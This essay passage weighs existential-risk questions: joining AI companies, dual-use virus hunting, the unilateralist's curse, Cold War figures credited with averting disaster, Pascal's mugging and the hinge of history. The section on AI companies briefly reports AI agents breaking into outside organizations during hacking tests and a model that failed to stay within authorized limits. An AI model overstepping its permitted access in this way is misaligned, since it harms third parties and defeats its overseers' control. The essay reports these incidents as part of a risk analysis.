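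In the same discussion, the defender also thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF, and argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have used it or something equally good. Another participant objected that the safety benefits would then have arrived anyway. The defender answered that doing things sooner matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so it is unfair to count the whole benefit of RLHF while treating its commercial effects as inevitable.

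### Whether careful people should join an AI company

Many people who fear AI work for the companies that build it. Their argument usually has four premises:

- Others will build very capable AI soon, whatever a careful person decides.
- The risk is lower if a careful company is among the leaders.
- Careful employees can change what their company does.
- These benefits outweigh the harm from making AI progress faster.

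Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% sure that all four are true. If joining would do as much harm when any premise is false as it would do good when all are true, 41% is too low to justify joining. This calculation is probably too pessimistic. An employee who can't change the company may only waste their time. The premises may also not be independent, since someone who expects a careful company to help may also expect its careful employees to matter.

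A talented engineer who joins a leading AI company may bring dangerous systems forward by a few hours or days, even if others would eventually have built them, and thousands of such engineers may bring them forward by years. The assumption that others will build these systems also becomes partly self-fulfilling when every company uses it to justify competing.

A leading AI company that is careful can study the most capable models, show competitors that safeguards are practical, and speak to governments with some authority. Competition limits these benefits. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its own safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.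 These changes may be sensible for a company that expects others to race ahead, but as a result the least careful competitor helps set the standard for the rest.

Both companies have nevertheless stopped some of their work. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

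The shelved release is the best evidence here that careful employees matter, since somebody had to run those tests and managers had to act on the results. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they came after the companies' own systems had attacked outsiders, when any company with good legal advice might have paused. Meta, which has much weaker ties to the safety community, also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

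In September 2026 Dario Amodei publicly called for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace, and Sam Altman agreed that it was necessary. A critic outside the industry could not have got that response so easily. But if the companies don't slow down, the influence that careful people gained by joining them will have produced a statement without making the outcome safer.

The effect on risk also depends on the job. Someone who runs tests that can stop a release has a better chance of reducing the risk than someone who makes training cheaper, even if both joined for the same reason. Applicants can ask whether the company has ever delayed a product because of the team they would join, and can consider what would make them resign. People who can't name anything in advance may shift their limits as their employer shifts its own.

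### Knowledge that helps attackers

Research on pathogens can help both doctors and attackers. A study may show that something dangerous is possible, which saves an attacker from trying ideas that don't work. Warnings can also help attackers. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

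In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme led by Washington State University. Researchers were to collect samples from animals in Africa, Asia and Latin America, look for thousands of unknown viruses, and study the ones that seemed most dangerous to people. Supporters hoped the programme would help countries notice outbreaks sooner and help scientists start work on vaccines and treatments earlier. They could also point out that undiscovered viruses can still infect people.

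Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the search could do more harm than good. Most animal viruses never cause a pandemic, but people with the right skills could use a public list of those most likely to do so to choose which ones to make, and nobody could withdraw the list later. He also doubted that the benefits would be large, because researchers can't test whether a vaccine protects people from a disease that nobody has yet caught. Field workers might also infect themselves while collecting samples. USAID ended the programme in 2023.

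The dispute partly depends on which catastrophes a person wants to prevent. Suppose a programme like DEEP VZN cut the risk of extinction from natural pandemics by a tenth and raised the risk from engineered ones by a hundredth of its current level. Using the survey estimates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones, the programme would remove 50 microdooms and add 200. It might still save lives on average if ordinary natural pandemics are much more common than deliberate attacks. The tenth and the hundredth are invented to illustrate how an effort can improve public health while making human extinction more likely.

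Stopping such research also has a drawback, because defenders need to know what to defend against. Researchers can reduce the danger without identifying the worst virus, by improving surveillance of human infections or by working on ventilation and protective equipment that help against any airborne pathogen.

### When one person's mistake is enough

A single laboratory can publish a dangerous result even if every other laboratory would have kept it secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations of this kind. If *N* people judge independently, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking that a harmful act is worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them does it is

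$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If any one of ten people can act alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and in a large group that person is usually too optimistic. The highest bidder in an auction tends to pay too much for the same reason.

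Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this but hadn't. Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. Funding can work the same way. If nine donors reject a project because they think it would do harm, the tenth can still pay for it.

The 65% figure depends on people's errors being independent. If all ten had read the same essays and always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10%. For real groups, the chance is somewhere in between.

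One remedy is for people to discuss the evidence before anyone acts. But this takes time, they may not know who else is in the same position, and they may be trying to avoid telling others about a dangerous discovery. A person can also set a higher bar for acting alone, just as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than their own estimate of an item's value. In one of the paper's models, in which people's errors are typically as large as the true differences in value, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two people and 1 for four. But to calculate this threshold, each person must estimate how many others could act and how large their errors are.

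People can also defer to a law, a professional body or a majority vote. In 1974, American biologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. When no vote is possible, someone can estimate the likely result and act on that.

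A vote greatly reduces the danger in the example. At least six of the ten people would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.015%, compared with 65% if each acts alone. But a vote can also block good ideas. Suppose an act would be beneficial, but each of the ten has only a 30% chance of recognizing this. The chance that it gets done is 97% if they act independently and about 5% if they vote.

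Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. They also concede that it is unclear whether conformity would have improved history overall, a point that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses against them. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that scientists today have stronger incentives to be original than scholars did when the Church could punish them.

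A vote also has to include the right people. If only those able to build a dangerous technology can vote, most voters will be people who already thought it was worth building. AI companies have this problem when they consult each other about how fast to develop AI. Including everyone the decision affects would be fairer but far slower, and many of those voters would know little about the technology. National laws can bind every company in a country, but the most permissive government can still let its own companies go ahead.

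## Four individuals said to have averted disaster

A missile alarm leaves only a few minutes to decide, so one officer's judgement may matter a great deal. Stanislav Petrov had to judge such an alarm on 26 September 1983. A page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, quotes a description of his choice as "the most important decision of all time". The headline of Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) calls Vasili Arkhipov the reason most people alive today exist. According to the EA Forum's *Viktor Zhdanov*, the philosopher William MacAskill and others have argued that Zhdanov, who proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox, did more good than any other individual in history. Admirers of the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson credit him with the treaty that bans biological weapons.

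These claims can't all be true. If Petrov and Arkhipov each saved most of humanity, Zhdanov ranks third at best. The credibility of each claim depends on what the person did, what else could have prevented disaster, what would probably have happened without them, and how good the sources are.

### Petrov and the satellite alarm

Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported that five American missiles were on their way. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The system's designers were proud that computers assessed its signals instead of people, so contradicting it took courage.

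Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer and expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had received a report of an attack and had only minutes to decide. A specialist on Russian nuclear forces has given a more reassuring account, in which at least three more command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, would have assessed the alarm, and only the people at the very top could have decided to act on it.

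Soviet planners had also designed their forces to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. In the 1980s they were working towards a faster response, in which some missiles would be launched while an attack was still under way. The specialist argues that under either plan, Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching missiles. Until then, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate but did not launch anything.

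Part of the disagreement arises because Blair was describing leaders who already believed the report, whereas three command centres would first have had to miss the mistake. If each had an independent 90% chance of noticing it, all three would have missed it one time in 1,000. But their judgements wouldn't have been independent, because they relied on the same satellites and a confirmation from Petrov would have made the next officer less likely to object. If the three centres always made the same judgement, the chance of them all missing the mistake would have been one in ten.

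The rest of the disagreement is about what the leaders would then have done. Frightened leaders can depart from military plans, but these plans also limited what was possible, and the specialist thinks the country's geography ruled out launching on a warning alone. If there was a 10% chance that the mistake would have reached the leaders, and a 10% chance that they would then have launched without waiting for explosions, Petrov averted a 1% chance of nuclear war. Both 10% figures are guesses, and the specialist accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

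The evidence for what Petrov did is fairly good. The journalist David Hoffman interviewed him for the book *The Dead Hand*. The specialist, who helped Hoffman with his research, sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. A semi-official Russian history also mentions the incident, but dates it to July. As far as the specialist knows, Petrov never claimed to have prevented a nuclear war.

### Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo

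In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, four Soviet submarines sailed towards Cuba. Each carried a nuclear torpedo that the US Navy didn't know about. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack tore a hole in the hull.

On 27 October, American ships found one of these submarines, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. The US had explained the signal to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine captains later said they never received the message. John Peterson, an officer on one of the American ships, acknowledged the charges might have sounded very different from below. The crews were also in terrible condition. In his diary of the voyage, the submariner Anatoly Andreyev described extreme heat, a lack of fresh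 air, and men losing 30% to 40% of their weight.

Arkhipov was on board as chief of staff of the submarine brigade. The two main accounts of what happened next disagree about whether the danger came before or after the submarine surfaced.

The better-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on B-59. Peace News compared his story with those of two other officers on board, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov. All three said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo while B-59 was still underwater, then changed his mind and surfaced. Peace News says that Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire the torpedo, and that Arkhipov probably helped change his mind, as Orlov claimed.

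Arkhipov himself described a crisis on the surface. The National Security Archive (2022) published his only known public account, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997. When Savitsky climbed onto the conning tower, American planes were flying 20 to 30 metres overhead, with searchlights on and guns firing past the submarine. The captain was blinded and confused. Arkhipov said a captain in that position could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have doubted that the war had begun. He left out his own role and used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline.

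Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

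If Ketov is right, Arkhipov and a blocked stairway both helped prevent the weapon from being fired, and nobody had begun to prepare it. If Orlov is right, the crew had at least received the order to prepare it. But if firing really required three officers to agree, the third could also have refused.

None of this testimony is ideal. Ketov was on a different submarine, and neither he nor the three officers on B-59 witnessed the exchange on the tower. By 1997 Savitsky had died and Arkhipov was the only surviving eyewitness to his reaction, but Arkhipov was angry about the publicity, which he saw as an attempt to discredit the Soviet armed forces. American logbooks establish when and where the Navy confronted B-59, but not what its officers said to each other. The Soviet commanders' draft report of December 1962 doesn't mention the incident, and the relevant Russian files remain classified.

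When the story became widely known in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, told reporters that the "sound bite" was "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Evidence published since then supports a more modest claim, that a captain under great strain seems to have come close to using a nuclear weapon and that Arkhipov probably helped to stop him.

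Even a nuclear explosion at sea would not have made full-scale war certain. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would have had to decide how to respond, and neither had ordered the attack. If there was a one in five chance that Savitsky would have fired without Arkhipov there, and a one in four chance that a shot would have led to full-scale war (both numbers are also guesses), Arkhipov averted a 5% chance of war.

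### Meselson and the renunciation of biological weapons

In 1967 Meselson helped write a letter asking President Lyndon Johnson to review US policy on chemical and biological weapons, and about 5,000 scientists signed it. He later wrote papers on the subject for his former Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger, who had become President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the US would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Most countries have since joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. In Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018), the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter calls Meselson more responsible for the convention than anyone else.

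Nixon had plenty of other support for his decision. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), Kissinger presented his findings to the National Security Council, which overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary. In an email exchange with Hoffman, the journalist who had interviewed Petrov, Meselson himself wrote that even the office of the Secretary of Defense had told Nixon that the US had little need for biological weapons (Hoffman 2010, *nixon decision of 1969*). Meselson thought Nixon had concluded that the weapons would make the world harder to manage.

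It is less clear whether officials also thought the weapons didn't work. Nixon called them unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, but Hoffman had read thousands of pages of test reports that suggested otherwise. By 1969, the tests had spread live agents over areas of up to 7,000 square kilometres, and the researchers expected high casualties if anyone did the same over a city. But the man who wrote these reports had been involved with the programme, so he had a reason to present it as a success. Meselson had heard second-hand that an army general considered the reports inaccurate. Hoffman found a memo showing that 12 of the 30 tables used to estimate casualties contained errors, some by a factor of ten.

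Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* accepts that the tests had shown the weapons' power to kill. It suggests that Nixon played this down to discourage poorer countries from acquiring biological weapons as a cheap alternative to nuclear ones, and that criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam also influenced him. If so, Nixon had strategic and political reasons to end the programme whether or not Meselson had written to Kissinger.

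The evidence of Meselson's influence is better for Nixon's decision in February 1970 to give up all toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to keep toxins if the military could make them chemically, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them however they were made. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes the decision to Meselson alone, though it may overstate his role because it introduces an interview with him. But an outside adviser is more likely to have made a difference when a president overrules his defence secretary and his generals than when nearly everybody already agrees.

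How much danger the two decisions removed depends largely on what the Soviet Union did. It started an arms race based on genetic engineering, although The New York Times (1994) thought that Nixon had acted just in time to prevent one, and gave him and Meselson more credit than almost anyone else for the superpowers' restraint. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) concludes that Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a very large programme that would use genetic engineering. The programme ran for more than 20 years in violation of the convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a massive expansion just as the Soviet Union signed the convention.

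Zilinskas lists distrust of Nixon's announcement among the causes. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the Americans were secretly continuing their programme and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. The renunciation ended the American weapons programme and may have discouraged other countries, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme. If the US had continued, the Soviet programme might have grown even larger, and American laboratories could have had accidents of their own.

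American records show in some detail why Nixon made his decision. The Soviet documents are still secret, so historians rely on former employees of the Soviet programme. In an earlier article, Zilinskas noted that they had described only the supposedly civilian part of the programme, while the Ministry of Defence ran the larger part in strict secrecy.

### Zhdanov and smallpox

In May 1958 Zhdanov, then the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox. He argued that a worldwide campaign could succeed within ten years and would cost much less than vaccinating people forever. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that would survive in hot countries. The assembly voted unanimously for a campaign, although it had rejected a similar proposal as unrealistic three years earlier. Works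 in Progress' *The story of Viktor Zhdanov* (2020) emphasizes how persuasive Zhdanov was.

In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, the historian Erez Manela describes a much slower start. The assembly first asked only for a report on what a campaign would require. In 1959 it adopted eradication as a goal but provided no special funds. For several years, the programme had $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field. The US, the WHO's largest donor, preferred a campaign against malaria. The smallpox programme received serious funding and staff only in 1967, and it eliminated the disease ten years later.

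The US changed its mind for reasons that had little to do with Zhdanov. Mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT, and the malaria campaign was failing. Smallpox was an easier target because the virus had no animal host, infected people had visible symptoms, and a good vaccine already existed. By 1962, several American health experts considered it the best candidate for eradication. In 1965 President Johnson wanted to show that the US cared about international cooperation, partly because the Vietnam War was damaging its reputation. Smallpox eradication was cheap and uncontroversial, so he promised to support it.

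This suggests that somebody would probably have launched a campaign without Zhdanov. The Soviet government also had its own reasons to propose one, because travellers brought in hundreds of cases a year and it wanted more influence in international health. But the American experts compared diseases four years after Zhdanov had put smallpox on the WHO's agenda, so he may have influenced their opinions. Johnson also had an existing programme to endorse. The campaign eventually used more than two billion doses of vaccine, which only the Soviet Union could produce.

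Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967. If Zhdanov brought eradication forward by two years, he saved about four million lives, and if by ten years, about 20 million. If nobody else would have achieved it even by 2026, the number would be close to 100 million, though ordinary vaccination would have prevented many of those deaths. MacAskill's claim is plausible only towards the upper end of this range, and even there Edward Jenner, who invented the vaccine, is a strong rival to Zhdanov.

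The campaign also departed from Zhdanov's plan. He had proposed compulsory vaccination of everyone in the affected countries, with finding and isolating cases as a fallback. According to Manela, surveillance and targeted vaccination turned out to be much more important. The people who discovered this and those who put it into practice share the credit with Zhdanov.

Zhdanov's later career complicates the claim further. *In praise of Viktor Zhdanov* (Irlam, 2012) calls him the most important person of the last millennium but adds that he was "no angel", because he took part in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who helped run the programme's civilian side, wrote in his memoirs that Zhdanov chaired a government council on molecular biology and genetics that guided the work. It is unclear how much this council decided, because the military kept its part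 of the programme secret even from people like Domaradskij.

Zhdanov was probably not the main person behind the programme. Nearly all the former weapons scientists interviewed for Zilinskas's research considered another biologist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, the most influential in winning political support for it. So a defender could argue that the programme would have gone ahead without Zhdanov. But the same reasoning reduces his credit for the smallpox campaign, since the Americans might have started it without him.

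### Whether humanity was at stake

Smallpox was never an existential risk. It killed about 30% of the people it infected, yet humanity had lived with it for more than 3,000 years, and the population was growing quickly when Zhdanov spoke.

The biological weapons that Nixon gave up probably couldn't have caused extinction either. The bacterium that causes tularemia was one of the main agents tested, and it doesn't normally spread from person to person, so an attacker would have had to spray it over every populated area on Earth. Meselson (1970) was looking further ahead when he wrote to Nixon that future generations might see his decision as "a crucial choice in the life of our species". Genetic engineering could eventually produce something far worse, but the Soviet Union pursued that possibility despite Nixon's decision.

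A nuclear war could have killed far more people at once, though probably not everyone. The median forecasts in the 2022 tournament implied that 2% to 7% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. These shares are only a rough guide, because the superpowers' arsenals in 1962 and 1983 were different from those in 2022. If Petrov averted a 1% chance of war, he removed 200 to 700 microdooms. If Arkhipov averted a 5% chance, he removed 1,000 to 3,500.

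By comparison, the logarithmic model of AI safety careers gives about 16 microdooms for one more person in a field of 1,100. On these assumptions, each officer did as much in a few minutes as 12 to 220 such careers, even though the world would probably have survived without him. That difference is very large, but much smaller than the headlines suggest. If the guess for Petrov were 0.01% instead of 1%, his contribution would equal less than half of one career.

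Zhdanov may have saved the most lives if only people alive at the time count. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would have caused about 470 million deaths in 1983 and 310 million in 1962. Averting a 1% chance of the 1983 war saves nearly five million people in expectation, and averting a 5% chance of the 1962 war saves about 15 million. If Zhdanov brought smallpox eradication forward by ten years, he saved 20 million. The officers would have saved more if the war were assumed to be deadlier, or if future generations counted. At Bostrom's ten billion lives per microdoom, Petrov's 200 microdooms equal two trillion lives, 100,000 times as many as Zhdanov's 20 million.

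### How famous cases are chosen

The Future of Life Institute (2020) has given all four men its annual Future of Life Award, which goes to people who did a great deal of good "without receiving much recognition at the time". Arkhipov won it in 2017, Petrov in 2018 and Meselson in 2019. Zhdanov shared it in 2020 with William Foege, an American doctor who also fought smallpox.

The institute is right to thank such people, but a list of winners can't show how often anyone gets such a chance. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of averting a disaster, or that ten people each have a one in ten chance. In both cases, about one person succeeds and wins an award. The winner's story may be the same, but someone deciding whether to take the same path would be 100 times more likely to succeed in the second case.

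Any estimate of that chance has to include the people who tried and failed. Someone made a similar proposal three years before Zhdanov, and the assembly rejected it. Campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever and malaria also had determined supporters, and the malaria campaign had far more money than the early smallpox programme. Of these four diseases, only smallpox has been eradicated. A young doctor inspired by Zhdanov in 1958 might just as easily have joined the malaria campaign.

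Soviet early-warning systems produced many false alarms, including one in the 1970s that apparently involved a training tape, and none led to a launch. Most of the officers who dealt with them are unknown. This record suggests that such errors were usually caught, which makes it less likely that everything depended on Petrov. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because if one of those alarms had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the record.

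The record is also missing some successes. The Soviet commanders kept the B-59 incident quiet for decades, and other people may have prevented disasters that nobody has heard about. Opportunities to avert a catastrophe could therefore be more common than the award suggests, even if fame makes the known cases look more decisive than they were.

Petrov and Arkhipov couldn't have planned to be in a position to avert disaster. No officer could know which satellite would fail or on whose shift, and Arkhipov happened to be on one of four submarines. People could still prepare for such an emergency by learning to stay calm and question their instruments, and a navy or an air force can train everyone this way without knowing who will need it. But any one recruit who joined the Soviet armed forces hoping to prevent a nuclear war would have been very unlikely to get the chance.

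Meselson and Zhdanov are better models for a career, because both chose a goal and worked towards it for years. They also used positions they already held, Meselson as a Harvard professor who knew Kissinger and Zhdanov as a deputy minister with experience of eliminating smallpox in the Soviet Union. But in both cases, other people were working towards similar goals.

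## Whether anyone should expect to have so much influence

Petrov learned that his position was critical only when the alarm went off, but some people who work on existential risk believe in advance that theirs is. Critics reply that this belief is so unlikely to be true that almost no argument could justify it.

### One in a billion or one in 10,000

In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a critic on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky seemed to think he was nearly the most important person in history. The critic argued that nobody can have a good reason to believe this about themselves before they have visibly and decisively changed humanity's fate. Yudkowsky asked whether this meant no one was ever allowed to believe they were saving the world.

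The discussion turned to Friendly AI, meaning AI more capable than humans that reliably acts in humanity's interests. Another participant thought nobody could reasonably be highly confident of all of these beliefs at once:

- that they are critical to a Friendly AI project with a significant chance of success
- that there is no significant chance of Friendly AI without that project
- that the world is doomed without Friendly AI

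Someone who is 90% sure of each belief, and treats them as independent, should be only 73% sure of all three. The participant thought that anything above 5% was unreasonable. Yudkowsky said his own probability was certainly below 70%, but he objected mainly to how readers were reasoning. He thought they had decided that the conclusion was too grandiose to believe and were working backwards to reject the premises, instead of judging each premise on its own evidence.

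Whether advanced AI is dangerous doesn't depend on how Yudkowsky sees himself. But people overestimate their own importance far more often than they hold critical positions, so when someone reaches a grandiose conclusion about themselves, that is some evidence that the premise about that person's role is mistaken.

The critic then gave Yudkowsky less than a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding in a critical role on his project. A commenter replied with a crude estimate:

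- the chance that the world can build human-level AI within a few decades: 10%
- the chance that, if so, a team of "supergeniuses" could build a Friendly one first: 1%
- the chance that Yudkowsky puts such a team together: 10%

The product is 1 in 10,000. The commenter added that the critic didn't have to trust this estimate much for it to matter. With a 10% chance that it is right and a 90% chance that one in a billion is right, the answer is

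$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

The critic would have to give the commenter's estimate less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right to stay below one in a billion. The critic replied that similar remarks could justify nearly anything. But they still needed a reason to be so sure that the commenter's estimate was wrong, even though averaging favours whoever offers the highest number.

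Another participant, arguing about the probability that a religion is true, suggested a way to test such confidence. An imaginary machine prints only ones if a claim is true, and ones and zeros at random if it is false. Each one printed doubles the odds in favour of the claim, so a one-in-a-billion claim reaches even odds after 30 ones in a row. Anyone who would think the claim as likely as not after only 15 ones really gave it a probability of about 1 in 30,000 at first.

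The commenter's answer, 1 in 100,000, is also more modest than the argument around it. If the world would have been lost without Yudkowsky's team, that answer equals 10 microdooms, less than the 16 that the logarithmic model gives for one more recruit in a field of 1,100.

### Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

Yudkowsky himself had worried about claims of enormous influence. In 2007 he invented Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to run our world as a computer simulation and offers to save a vast number of simulated people in return for $5. Yudkowsky would put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10¹⁸, but the stranger can always name a number of people large enough to make up for the low probability.

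The problem arises from a common way of setting a prior, in which each extra bit needed to describe a claim halves its probability. A 20-bit claim therefore starts at about one in a million. But some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, and a googolplex is a one followed by a googol zeros. Replacing "a googol lives" with "a googolplex lives" hardly lengthens the stranger's story, but it increases the promised benefit by far more than it lowers the probability.

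The economist Robin Hanson suggested a leverage penalty, which Yudkowsky (2013) develops in *Pascal’s Muggle*. If one person can decide the fate of *X* others, very few people can be in that position, so a randomly chosen person has a chance of roughly 1/*X* of being one of them. Let *L* be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier it is if the stranger is honest than if the stranger is lying. While the probability remains small, the expected number of lives saved is about

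$$X \times \frac{1}{X} \times L = L$$

The *X* cancels out, so the stranger gains nothing by promising more. With no evidence, *L* is 1 and the $5 saves one life in expectation. Yudkowsky noticed that this would still be an excellent bargain, so he also keeps the penalty for complicated stories. If the story takes 20 bits to describe, the $5 saves about a millionth of a life in expectation, or one life per $5 million.

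Unlike Karnofsky's adjustment for noisy estimates, the leverage penalty depends on how many people one person could affect if the claim were true, so it applies even to a careful calculation.

Evidence can overcome the penalty if the numbers aren't too large. Yudkowsky supposes that the part of the universe humans could reach has room for about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the 100 billion people who have lived on Earth so far. The prior probability of being one of them is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes send the brain around a million bits per second. Looking around an ordinary room on Earth is therefore enough, unless huge numbers of simulated people see the same thing.

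Yudkowsky then considers someone who might be one of 10,000 major contributors to a project that saves the future. Among 100 billion people, that is a further improbability of only one in ten million. He thinks the experience of donating to such a project can easily provide enough evidence to overcome it. This step is much weaker, because clicking a donation button shows that someone is a donor, but the experience is the same whether the project will save the world or achieve nothing.

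If a googolplex people are supposedly at stake, no evidence a person could receive would justify believing the claim. In Yudkowsky's story, the stranger tears open the sky, and the victim calmly refuses to pay because the prior probability of the stranger's claim was one in a googolplex. Overcoming that prior would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, and a person receiving a million bits per second would get about 3 × 10¹⁵ in a century. The victim would always have more reason to suspect a hallucination than to believe the stranger.

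The victim, a physicist, then rejects a colleague's simple equations for dark energy, although they fit all the telescope data. The physicist reasons that if the equations were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and humans today would have too much influence over whether those people exist. This seems a bad reason to reject the equations, because the telescope data would support them equally well if humanity were certain to die out next year. The physicist could instead accept the equations and conclude that humanity has no real chance of surviving to use them, but that would be an equally strange conclusion to draw from a prior.

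Yudkowsky's partial solution lets the victim act on the evidence without believing the stranger. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, paying saves a billion lives in expectation, even though the probability of honesty remains tiny. He found this "overly clever", and said that if he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong. He knew of no better rule than a combined penalty for leverage and complexity, but called the problem "wide-open".

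### Whether this is the most influential time

Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history", because new technologies make the next few centuries dangerous and decisive. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill argues that we probably are not.

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it. Influence depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but wasn't influential. He tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will live.

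The definition matters to a donor who could wait. At a real return of 5% a year, invested money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good.

MacAskill's argument from base rates treats each of us as a random sample from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that any one of us is among the million most influential is one in 10¹⁸. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that probability from one in 100 million to 10% would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, that ratio is about three. The arguments that the present is uniquely influential are informal, and they concern technologies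 that mostly don't exist yet.

He also finds the conclusion "fishy". Every order of a shuffled deck is equally unlikely, but someone who deals all the cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect their reasoning. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si told his ruler that their time was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

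In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill guessed that people in about one century in a hundred would have strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the most influential time, even if it wasn't. If so, such evidence can multiply the odds by at most about 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Overall, he gave a range of 0.1% to 1%, which he said felt "very made-up".

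MacAskill's other argument is that if growing knowledge has made each period more influential than the last, people in the future will probably be more influential than we are. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing about most existential risks, believed that witches could summon storms, and thought slavery was natural. MacAskill thinks that person should have passed resources on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had studied nuclear winter, and population ethics barely existed as a field.

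He accepts that the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, so each person's resources are a relatively large share of the total, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of rapid growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within about 10,000 years of now. Dividing that equally among 100 centuries gives this century a 0.1% chance, the bottom of his range.

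### Objections to MacAskill's argument

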